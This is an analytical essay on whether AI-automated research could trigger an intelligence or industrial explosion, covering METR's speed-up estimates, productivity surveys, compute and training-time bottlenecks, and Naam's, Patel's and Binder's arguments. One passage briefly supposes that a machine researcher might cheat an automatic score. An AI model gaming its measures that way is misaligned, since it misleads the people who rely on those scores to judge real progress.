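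1. AI has roughly doubled the pace at which capabilities improve. This assumes that METR's central estimate is right, that AI caused most of the speed-up and that scores on well-specified tasks stand for capabilities in general.
2. Software must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before. Capabilities depend on software and on training compute. If compute has grown only at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra speed. This step assumes that software was already responsible for a large part of progress, since a smaller part would have to speed up even more.
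3. Research labour must then have risen four- to ninefold. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so the uplift has to be the square of the figure in step 2.
4. By now the uplift must be about tenfold. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at much the same rate as before. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. This assumes that the faster pace has lasted long enough for the remaining ideas to become noticeably harder.

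Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and small changes at the start have large effects by step 3. The table shows the first three steps for several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused all of the speed-up and that software used to account for half to two thirds of progress.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
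| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by a value of either 1.3 or 3, so the same reasoning allows an uplift from about 2 to 25 before step 4.

Step 3 is the most fragile. If labour and experiments each limited the other's contribution, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of discovery, so no uplift could make software improve 2.5 times as fast. If both that elasticity and METR's central estimate are right, part of the acceleration must have another cause, such as more computing power for experiments.

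Cotra's uplift is a gain in speed, as if researchers had ten days for every day in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because of the parallelisation penalty.

A tenfold uplift in October would also bring the loop closer to sustaining itself, but it could still fall short. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold implied that AI would have to make staff about nine times as productive by the time of Claude Opus 4.8. That threshold doubles with every five further points on the capabilities index, and Anthropic's newest internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8.

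### What researchers say about their own speed

Cotra finds it encouraging that the estimate matches what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The match only weakly supports a tenfold uplift, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

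In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which it randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by 20 percent (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

That measurement of the slowdown is out of date, and METR has not managed to produce a reliable newer one. It began a second trial in August 2025, but more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. The programmers who benefit most from AI are presumably the least willing to work without it, so their absence makes AI look less useful than it is. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

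Researchers rely on surveys because they lack good experiments. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked them separately about speed and value. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

The two differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but nobody would have bothered to build the dashboard without AI.

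Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The same workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiplier to be 2.5 in March 2027. If they are right, the multiplier is still growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

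Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains, with a median of fourfold in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without AI. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

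### Why more code is not the same as more research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

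Code output per engineer was far higher by autumn. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) cites a securities filing as reporting that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR published nothing to suggest that Anthropic's research had sped up by close to that factor.

In a July 2026 note giving his own view, Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what the eightfold figure would imply. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, where the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

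The uplift hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If the two cannot easily replace each other, people spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding more than 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If the two replace each other easily, people spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold gain in coding speed is enough to produce that much code.

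This stability is a coincidence specific to an 8-fold increase. For a 45-fold increase, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at 1 and 12 at 2. The autumn figure therefore fits both Cotra's estimate and an estimate less than half that size.

All of these results treat a new line of code as being as good as an old one. Kwa gives several reasons why it might not be:

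- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4.
- People write programs they would never have written by hand. At METR, someone built a tool to draw diagrams of how the tasks in a project depended on one another.
- Programming with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than their research needs.

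Kwa still thought that coding agents alone had probably raised researchers' output about 2.5-fold. He cites a rule in which the speed of research and development is labour uplift to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. By that rule, if computing power stays the same, a 2.5-fold uplift makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes a 3.5-fold uplift.

Cotra needs ten for what sounds like the same doubling, mainly because Kwa doubles the speed of research directly, while Cotra doubles overall progress, which requires software research to more than double. Cotra's calculation also allows for ideas having become harder to find.

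In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so AI was judging the importance of its own contribution.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't imply that research goes much faster. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

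### What people still do

The gains so far seem to come more from faster engineering than from better decisions about what to study. In an April 2026 passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two and that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR's finding in the autumn that AI could not yet do the most important work on its own is consistent with this.

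Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast because AI does the programming while people choose the experiments. If so, machines cannot yet do all software research, the source of the largest term in the explosion condition.

### A jump, a faster pace or a rising pace

One year of doubled progress could fit several different trends. Suppose a capability index gained 15 points in the year to October 2025 and 30 points in the year after. An unusually good model might have added the extra 15 points once, after which progress returned to its old rate. Progress might instead have settled at a new rate of 30 points a year, or the rate might still be rising.

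| Year to October | One-off jump | Steady faster pace | Rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| 2026 | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| 2027 | 15 points | 30 points | 60 points |

Steady gains on the ECI correspond to exponential growth in software efficiency, so only the rising pace would be super-exponential.

The case for a one-off jump centres on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model scored so well because it belonged to a new tier of larger models. If so, progress might slow towards its old rate as the computing power of later models returns to trend.

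Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, admits that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and no other change. Unreleased models make this interpretation less likely. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR also thought these models made a lasting change more plausible.

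If the change lasts, it will not be the first. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score from any developer began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls within the faster period.

The pace nearly doubled twice within two years, but a series of human inventions could produce the same pattern without any feedback from AI. The first near-doubling coincided with a new kind of model, and AI was doing little research at the time.

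Epoch AI fitted several types of curve to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. But several curves that bend upwards fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

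A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. A benchmark index might accelerate in the same way if it came to depend more on abilities that were already improving quickly, such as programming.

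If step 4 of Cotra's inference is right, AI's contribution must keep growing just to sustain a faster pace, and progress would slow again if the uplift stayed at ten. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The details of that analysis are among the parts Anthropic removed.

So far, the data fit a faster pace of progress at Anthropic better than a single jump, though the size of the increase in pace is very uncertain. They cannot show whether the pace will keep rising. Another year of scores would help, but only if the benchmarks can still measure progress. Anthropic's models already solve a growing share of the tasks in its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most important to AI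 research are getting harder to measure.

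## Computing power, experiments and time as limits

Even if machines could do every part of AI research as well as the best people, they would still need computers to test their ideas and time to train each new model. For research outside software, they would also need laboratories, patients and factories. If any of these limited the pace of research, greater intelligence might not be enough to produce a singularity.

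### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work. They usually test it by comparing a model trained with the change to one trained without it, and training both takes computing power. A company that gained a million machine researchers but no new chips might find most of them waiting to run experiments. But better researchers may need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully, stop hopeless ones early and learn from small models what will work in large ones.

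The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what it means for a software loop with a fixed stock of chips, once machines can replace human researchers:

- If the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for missing experiments, and the loop runs away if r, the returns to research, is above 1.
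- If it is exactly 1, the threshold is higher, because only labour grows while computing power stays fixed. When the two matter equally, r has to be above 2.
- If it is below 1, the chips put a ceiling on research effort. The loop then runs away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find this last condition fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed group of human researchers cause an explosion on their own.

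One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This response implied an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing power a weak constraint.

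Counting experiments instead of raw computing power reversed the result. If an experiment is useful only when its model is nearly as large as the best models of the day, experiments now require more computing power, because those models have grown so quickly. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model behind the estimate, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

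Both estimates rest on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

### How much faster research could go without more chips

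Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the elasticity to calculate how much an unlimited supply of machine researchers could speed up software progress on the same chips. It assumes that labour and computing power matter equally today.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
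| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in the wider economy mostly correspond to maximum speed-ups of between 2 and 100 times. The estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even infinitely many brilliant machines could make it only about six times as fast.

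Forethought expects the true limit to be higher than the economic estimates suggest. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the typical one.

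Better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. This doesn't help if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. But Forethought points out that software progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, leaving enough computing for fewer and fewer experiments of that size.

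That is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers rose steeply over the same period and may have partly made up for the missing experiments.

Small experiments can help predict how larger models will behave. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But small experiments can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and relatively small ones when it uses little. Someone who tested it only on small models might have underrated it.

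Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. In that case, limited computing power would hardly slow the early part of an explosion, though it might stop the explosion later. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite this bottleneck at 10 to 40 percent. It defines an explosion as software gains within a year that are equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

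The models published in 2026 have not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues list three separate possible bottlenecks: computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out of its model, so its simulations do not account for this limit. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers.

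### How long it takes to train a model

Training one of the largest models can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, only about four generations would fit into a year, however many researchers worked on each. As Ord showed, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date if every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time.

Growth could still be extremely fast. If each training run took two months and software became 30 times as efficient between runs, its efficiency would increase more than 700-million-fold in a year. The difficulty would be finding such a large improvement every two months.

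Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each improvement to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain in efficiency, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still train a model with the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. If they did this every time, all the runs together would take three months.

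But each generation in this example needs another 30-fold gain. Forethought has guessed that software could eventually become a trillion times more efficient, and even that would allow only about eight generations. The final training run would take less than 15 minutes, which is hard to imagine with anything like current methods.

Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example by giving it better tools or extra training in particular skills. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this allows, and they found no direct evidence on how strongly training time limits progress. Developers also have some choice over how long a training run takes. A company that feared being overtaken might train a smaller model, or pay for more chips, to finish sooner.

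### Laboratories, trials and factories

More chips or better software can shorten a training run, but some physical processes take a fixed time. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, and a biologist testing whether a treatment makes mice live longer has to wait for the mice to grow old.

Better researchers could still learn more from each trial, which would make the loop stronger but not much faster. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and testing takes eight years. If machines chose candidates so well that half of them worked, the same number of trials would produce five times as many working drugs, but the first would still take eight years.

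A good enough simulation of the human body might replace some trials. But its builders would need data from real patients to make it accurate, and regulators would probably want to see its predictions come true before relying on it.

Making and delivering things also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

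AI research depends on factories for its chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the wait for new computing power gets longer as projects get bigger. Its projection assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the wait. On that assumption, a giant computing cluster expected around 2030 on the present trend would instead be ready around 2035.

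A company could keep its training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips. That would leave less computing power for experiments, just when more researchers might be waiting to run them.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that even fully automated AI research would probably not lead to runaway progress. Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. This implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the roughly 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' numbers.

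Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, sums up four reasons Naam gave:

- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each further gain in ability speeds up research by less.
- Faster progress takes exponentially more computing power and money.
- AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

Later evidence has weakened Naam's last reason the most. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more. Their finding supports Naam's third reason but not his fourth.

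In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large groups of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains or make up for a weak feedback loop. This is the parallelisation problem that Trammell described.

None of this implies slow progress. Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Even a feedback loop that is slowing down can produce rapid progress at first. Forethought calculates that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling of software took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

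### Patel's case from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that machines would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects machines to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

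His main evidence is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. These are famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, so patiently trying combinations of known ideas could be very valuable. An AI researcher told him that people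 could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

Patel mainly argues that machines will soon be able to do AI research, while Naam argues that this research would not produce enough further progress. Both could be right, and some evidence fits both cases. Patel reports that over the summer of 2026, the heaviest users of AI among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth. The increase shows both how much they rely on AI and how quickly the cost is rising.

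### Checking a proof, a model and a drug

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language without waiting for events in the outside world. Models can therefore learn mathematics by trying problems repeatedly. A program marks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with many of the past year's gains in mathematics and programming.

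Automatic marking also makes models less dependent on human writing. Chan and colleagues project that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress. Models can produce their own practice material in fields where a computer can check the answers, but biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive tests.

AI research falls in between. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists several ways to score a new AI system, such as how well it predicts unfamiliar text or how quickly it learns a video game it has never seen. These scores are clear, but getting one can mean training a model first, which takes minutes for a tiny model and months for the largest. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, Patel's comparison with mathematics is a good one. If they don't, machine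 researchers will have far fewer chances to practise than machine mathematicians had.

One of Patel's critics objected that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a machine can't cheat. Patel answered that real improvements show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation but also works well for predicting text and generating images. Cheating on many tests is harder than cheating on one, though all of the tests might still fail to measure the same ability.

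Some research questions have no obvious score. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers judged the results. The agents handled the engineering but persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. The study covered only two questions, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it shows that doing well on automatically marked tests doesn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere.

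Even in mathematics, only some kinds of success are quick to check. In Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, the two discuss how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

A new drug is much harder to check than a proof. A machine might design it in a minute, but nobody will know for years whether it is safe and effective. A new kind of chip factory is also unproven until it is built and produces working chips. The speed of AI progress in mathematics is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI could advance medicine or manufacturing.

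### A major discovery with little effect on the loop

A discovery can be important and correct without speeding up research. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual method for the Fourier transform takes about n log n steps for n data points. Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the new algorithms take very slightly fewer steps.

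In November, OpenAI proved how much computation the Fourier transform needs in a standard theoretical model. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) gives the minimum as about n times the square root of log n operations for an input of length n.

Formulas like these describe how the work grows with the amount of data, but they leave out constant factors. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. If both methods had the same constant, the new one would take less than a quarter as many steps as the old one. If the new method's constant were ten times as large, it would take more than twice as many steps. It would then need fewer steps than the old method only with more than 10^30 data points, far more than any computer can store.

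Even if Fourier transforms became much faster in practice, AI research would benefit little. Training a language model consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so it would hardly speed up even if Fourier transforms took no time at all.

AlphaEvolve, an AI agent made by Google DeepMind, found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent, according to Whitfill and Wu. That saves almost a day in a three-month run, and about 70 improvements of the same size would halve the training time.

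### From software to technology as a whole

A technological singularity would need much more than rapid progress in AI software. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often make together: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any human, and that those machines will transform the world very soon afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) similarly discusses a technology explosion and an industrial explosion separately from progress in AI's own abilities.

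One version of the third claim is that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the steps that cannot speed up take no more than a tenth of research time today. That is plausible for much of software and mathematics, but much less so for drug development unless most of the waiting can be avoided.

Machines could also produce a century's worth of progress in a decade by running more projects at once. If laboratories tested ten times as many drugs, and each still took eight years, ten times as many would eventually reach patients every year. This works only when the projects are independent, because if each has to build on the results of the last, only one eight-year project can be finished in a decade.

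An explosion in AI software could be over before its first physical results appeared. Suppose software improved enormously within a year and then reached its limits. A drug designed in the first month would still be in trials, and a chip factory begun then would probably still be under construction. Other fields would gain a huge number of excellent AI researchers, but progress in those fields would then depend on laboratories, machines and materials. Robots that built factories could accelerate progress again, but more gradually than software had.

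Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even machines generally superior to people might not speed up technology much. The obstacles they mention are regulation, the time experiments take, and the need to set up supply chains for specialised materials.

Ordinary forecasting could fail even if only some fields accelerated. An AI that became far better at programming and cyberattacks within a few months might make the near future of banking or warfare very hard to predict, while new vaccines still took years to test. Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 is "going to look godlike" with or without one.

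## Whether a singularity could come without greater intelligence

A singularity might also come from robots that build more robots, a return to fast population growth, better institutions and wider education, or a large collection of narrow tools. Any of these would count against the claim that greater intelligence is necessary only if it formed a strong, fast feedback loop without any mind more intelligent than a human.

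### Robots that build robots

A car company that doubles its machines but keeps the same workers makes far fewer than twice as many cars. If machines do all the work, doubling the robots and factories about doubles output. Full automation of production therefore contributes exactly 1 to the explosion condition, the sum that must exceed 1 for runaway growth. Even without automated research, the economy would then be at the threshold and grow exponentially.

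In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast this growth could be. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate an economy can grow. With the production methods of 2017, a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy reinvests much less, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

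Each cycle of this loop includes building a factory. *AI industrial takeoff*, a more technical version of the same work, found that realistic construction times slow growth but do not prevent it, and that scarcer ores have little effect. Some readers objected that the most advanced chips might be the bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that an economy designed for growth could make up for long waits by building more chip factories at once.

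The existing economy is not designed for growth, and Binder expects its output to take several years to double at first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If useful robots created enormous demand at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Billions of people do physical work, so robots would still be a small part of the workforce.

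In the longer run the loop could become much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite fruit flies as evidence of how fast a small machine with a brain can copy itself. A fly takes about a week, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Flies also show that self-replication needs very little intelligence, though they only reproduce and don't invent anything.

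An industrial loop that still needs people soon runs short of them. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory in space that would make almost all its own parts but rely on a growing team of astronauts. If the factory doubled every year and its crew grew in proportion, a crew of ten would reach ten million in twenty years. On Earth, Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could move to those that remained until production had grown 20-fold, or a little over four doublings. Binder expects machines to be able to do the last tasks by then, but if they can't, the number of people would limit growth again.

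### Faster production and faster invention

Binder's calculation assumes no new technology. After doubling every year for ten years, the economy would produce about a thousand times as much as before, still using the methods of 2017. This would transform the world, and anyone who defines a singularity by economic growth would probably count it as one. But it would not be a technological singularity, because technology would not have improved.

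Machines would also have to do research, but automating very little of it is enough to push the sum in the explosion condition above 1. If machines did 5 percent of general research, for example, the sum would be just above 1, but each doubling of output would take only 1 or 2 percent less time than the one before.

Technology would also improve slowly. Suppose the number of machines doubles every year, people's research effort stays constant, and β, the strength of diminishing returns, is 3.1, which is Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy.

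| Share of general research done by machines | Yearly growth in research effort | Yearly improvement in technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 percent | falls towards 0 |
| 5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | 41 percent | 12 percent |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 25 percent |

With only 5 percent of research automated, an economy that doubled every year would advance technologically at roughly the same rate as an ordinary one. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research tasks. At a lower elasticity, the human tasks would hold back progress even more. Without much automated research, robots can therefore produce explosive growth in output but not in technology.

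### Karnofsky's short list

Karnofsky thinks it might be enough to automate a few activities: developing increasingly efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Together these could form a closed loop. The panels would power the computers and robots, the robots would mine the materials and build everything on the list, and the computers would run the AI that designs the next versions.

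The space probes matter because Earth has limited room and energy. Forethought estimates that capturing all the energy the Sun gives off would let chip production grow about a billion times further than energy captured on Earth allows.

The rest of the economy could lag far behind without stopping this loop. Binder makes the same point about his automated economy, which could grow just as fast even if AI couldn't replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But the four activities depend on many others, such as making the chemicals and precision equipment for chip factories. Karnofsky accepts that people could do only a very small set of the tasks, and that he hasn't explained how machines would run every experiment quickly.

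His list is a good argument that a singularity would not require machines to do every human job, but a weaker argument that it would not require greater intelligence, because designing better computers is one of the hardest kinds of research.

### The view that research matters less

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. The essay attributes about a fifth of this growth to research, with privately funded and public research contributing 0.2 percentage points each. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings.

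The essay also predicts that AI will replace many other workers before it can fully replace researchers. By its count, reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* contrasts this view with the more common expectation that an intelligence explosion will come before an industrial one.

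A fifth is probably too low an estimate of research's share of growth. Companies buy more equipment partly because new ideas make it worth buying, but the essay credits the resulting growth to investment. Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) credits it to whatever raised output in the first place. By his rough accounting, new ideas supplied about half of the growth in American income per person since the 1950s.

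Even if the essay is right about the past, it is mostly about what makes an economy larger. Extra workers and machines can enlarge an economy without any invention, so the broad-automation view supports an industrial explosion without superhuman minds more strongly than a technological one.

### More people

Population growth and technology once formed a loop, but richer societies now have fewer children. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives the United Nations' estimate of 2.3 births per woman worldwide, down from 3.3 in 1990. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports a newer estimate that the peak will come in 2056.

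A reversal of this trend would still not cause a singularity. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that in a standard model where people do the research, long-run economic growth is proportional to population growth, so biology limits both. If every woman had eight children who all survived, the population would quadruple every 25-year generation, growing 5.7 percent a year. Jones assumes that income per person grows a third as fast as population, so it would grow 1.9 percent a year, slightly less than the American average over the past 150 years.

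Kremer's assumptions are more favourable. Under them, technology grows twice as fast as population, at about 11 percent a year. But after a century of such growth there would be about two trillion people, and land and food would run short long before then unless technology had changed radically.

A shrinking population could eventually bring progress almost to a halt. Suppose technology now improves by 1 percent a year, β is 3 and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. Under Jones's equations, technology would never become more than about 59 percent better than today.

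### Better institutions and wider education

Wider education can also feed back into research, because a richer country can afford more schools and train more researchers. This loop has been powerful. In Jones's accounting for the United States since the 1950s, much more growth came from better use of people than from having more of them.

| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
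|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Less waste of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Everything in the table except population growth has a ceiling. Americans averaged about four years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, but people can't spend their whole lives in school. Ending the waste of talent caused by discrimination brings a large gain, but discrimination can fall only to zero, so a country can make that gain only once. In slides for a 2024 talk with the same title, Jones gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, who graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 and received only one job offer from a private firm, as a legal secretary. She later joined the Supreme Court.

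A lot of talent is still unused. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, and in 2016 women were less than 12 percent of American inventors. Jones imagines that development in China, India and elsewhere might multiply the number of researchers by three to seven. In his model, that would eventually make people 1.44 to 1.91 times as rich.

Adding far more researchers would not change the result. If 4 billion people did research, 400 times as many as now, income per person would rise only about 7.4-fold, even if moving them out of other work did not reduce output. That is roughly what a century of growth at 2 percent a year achieves.

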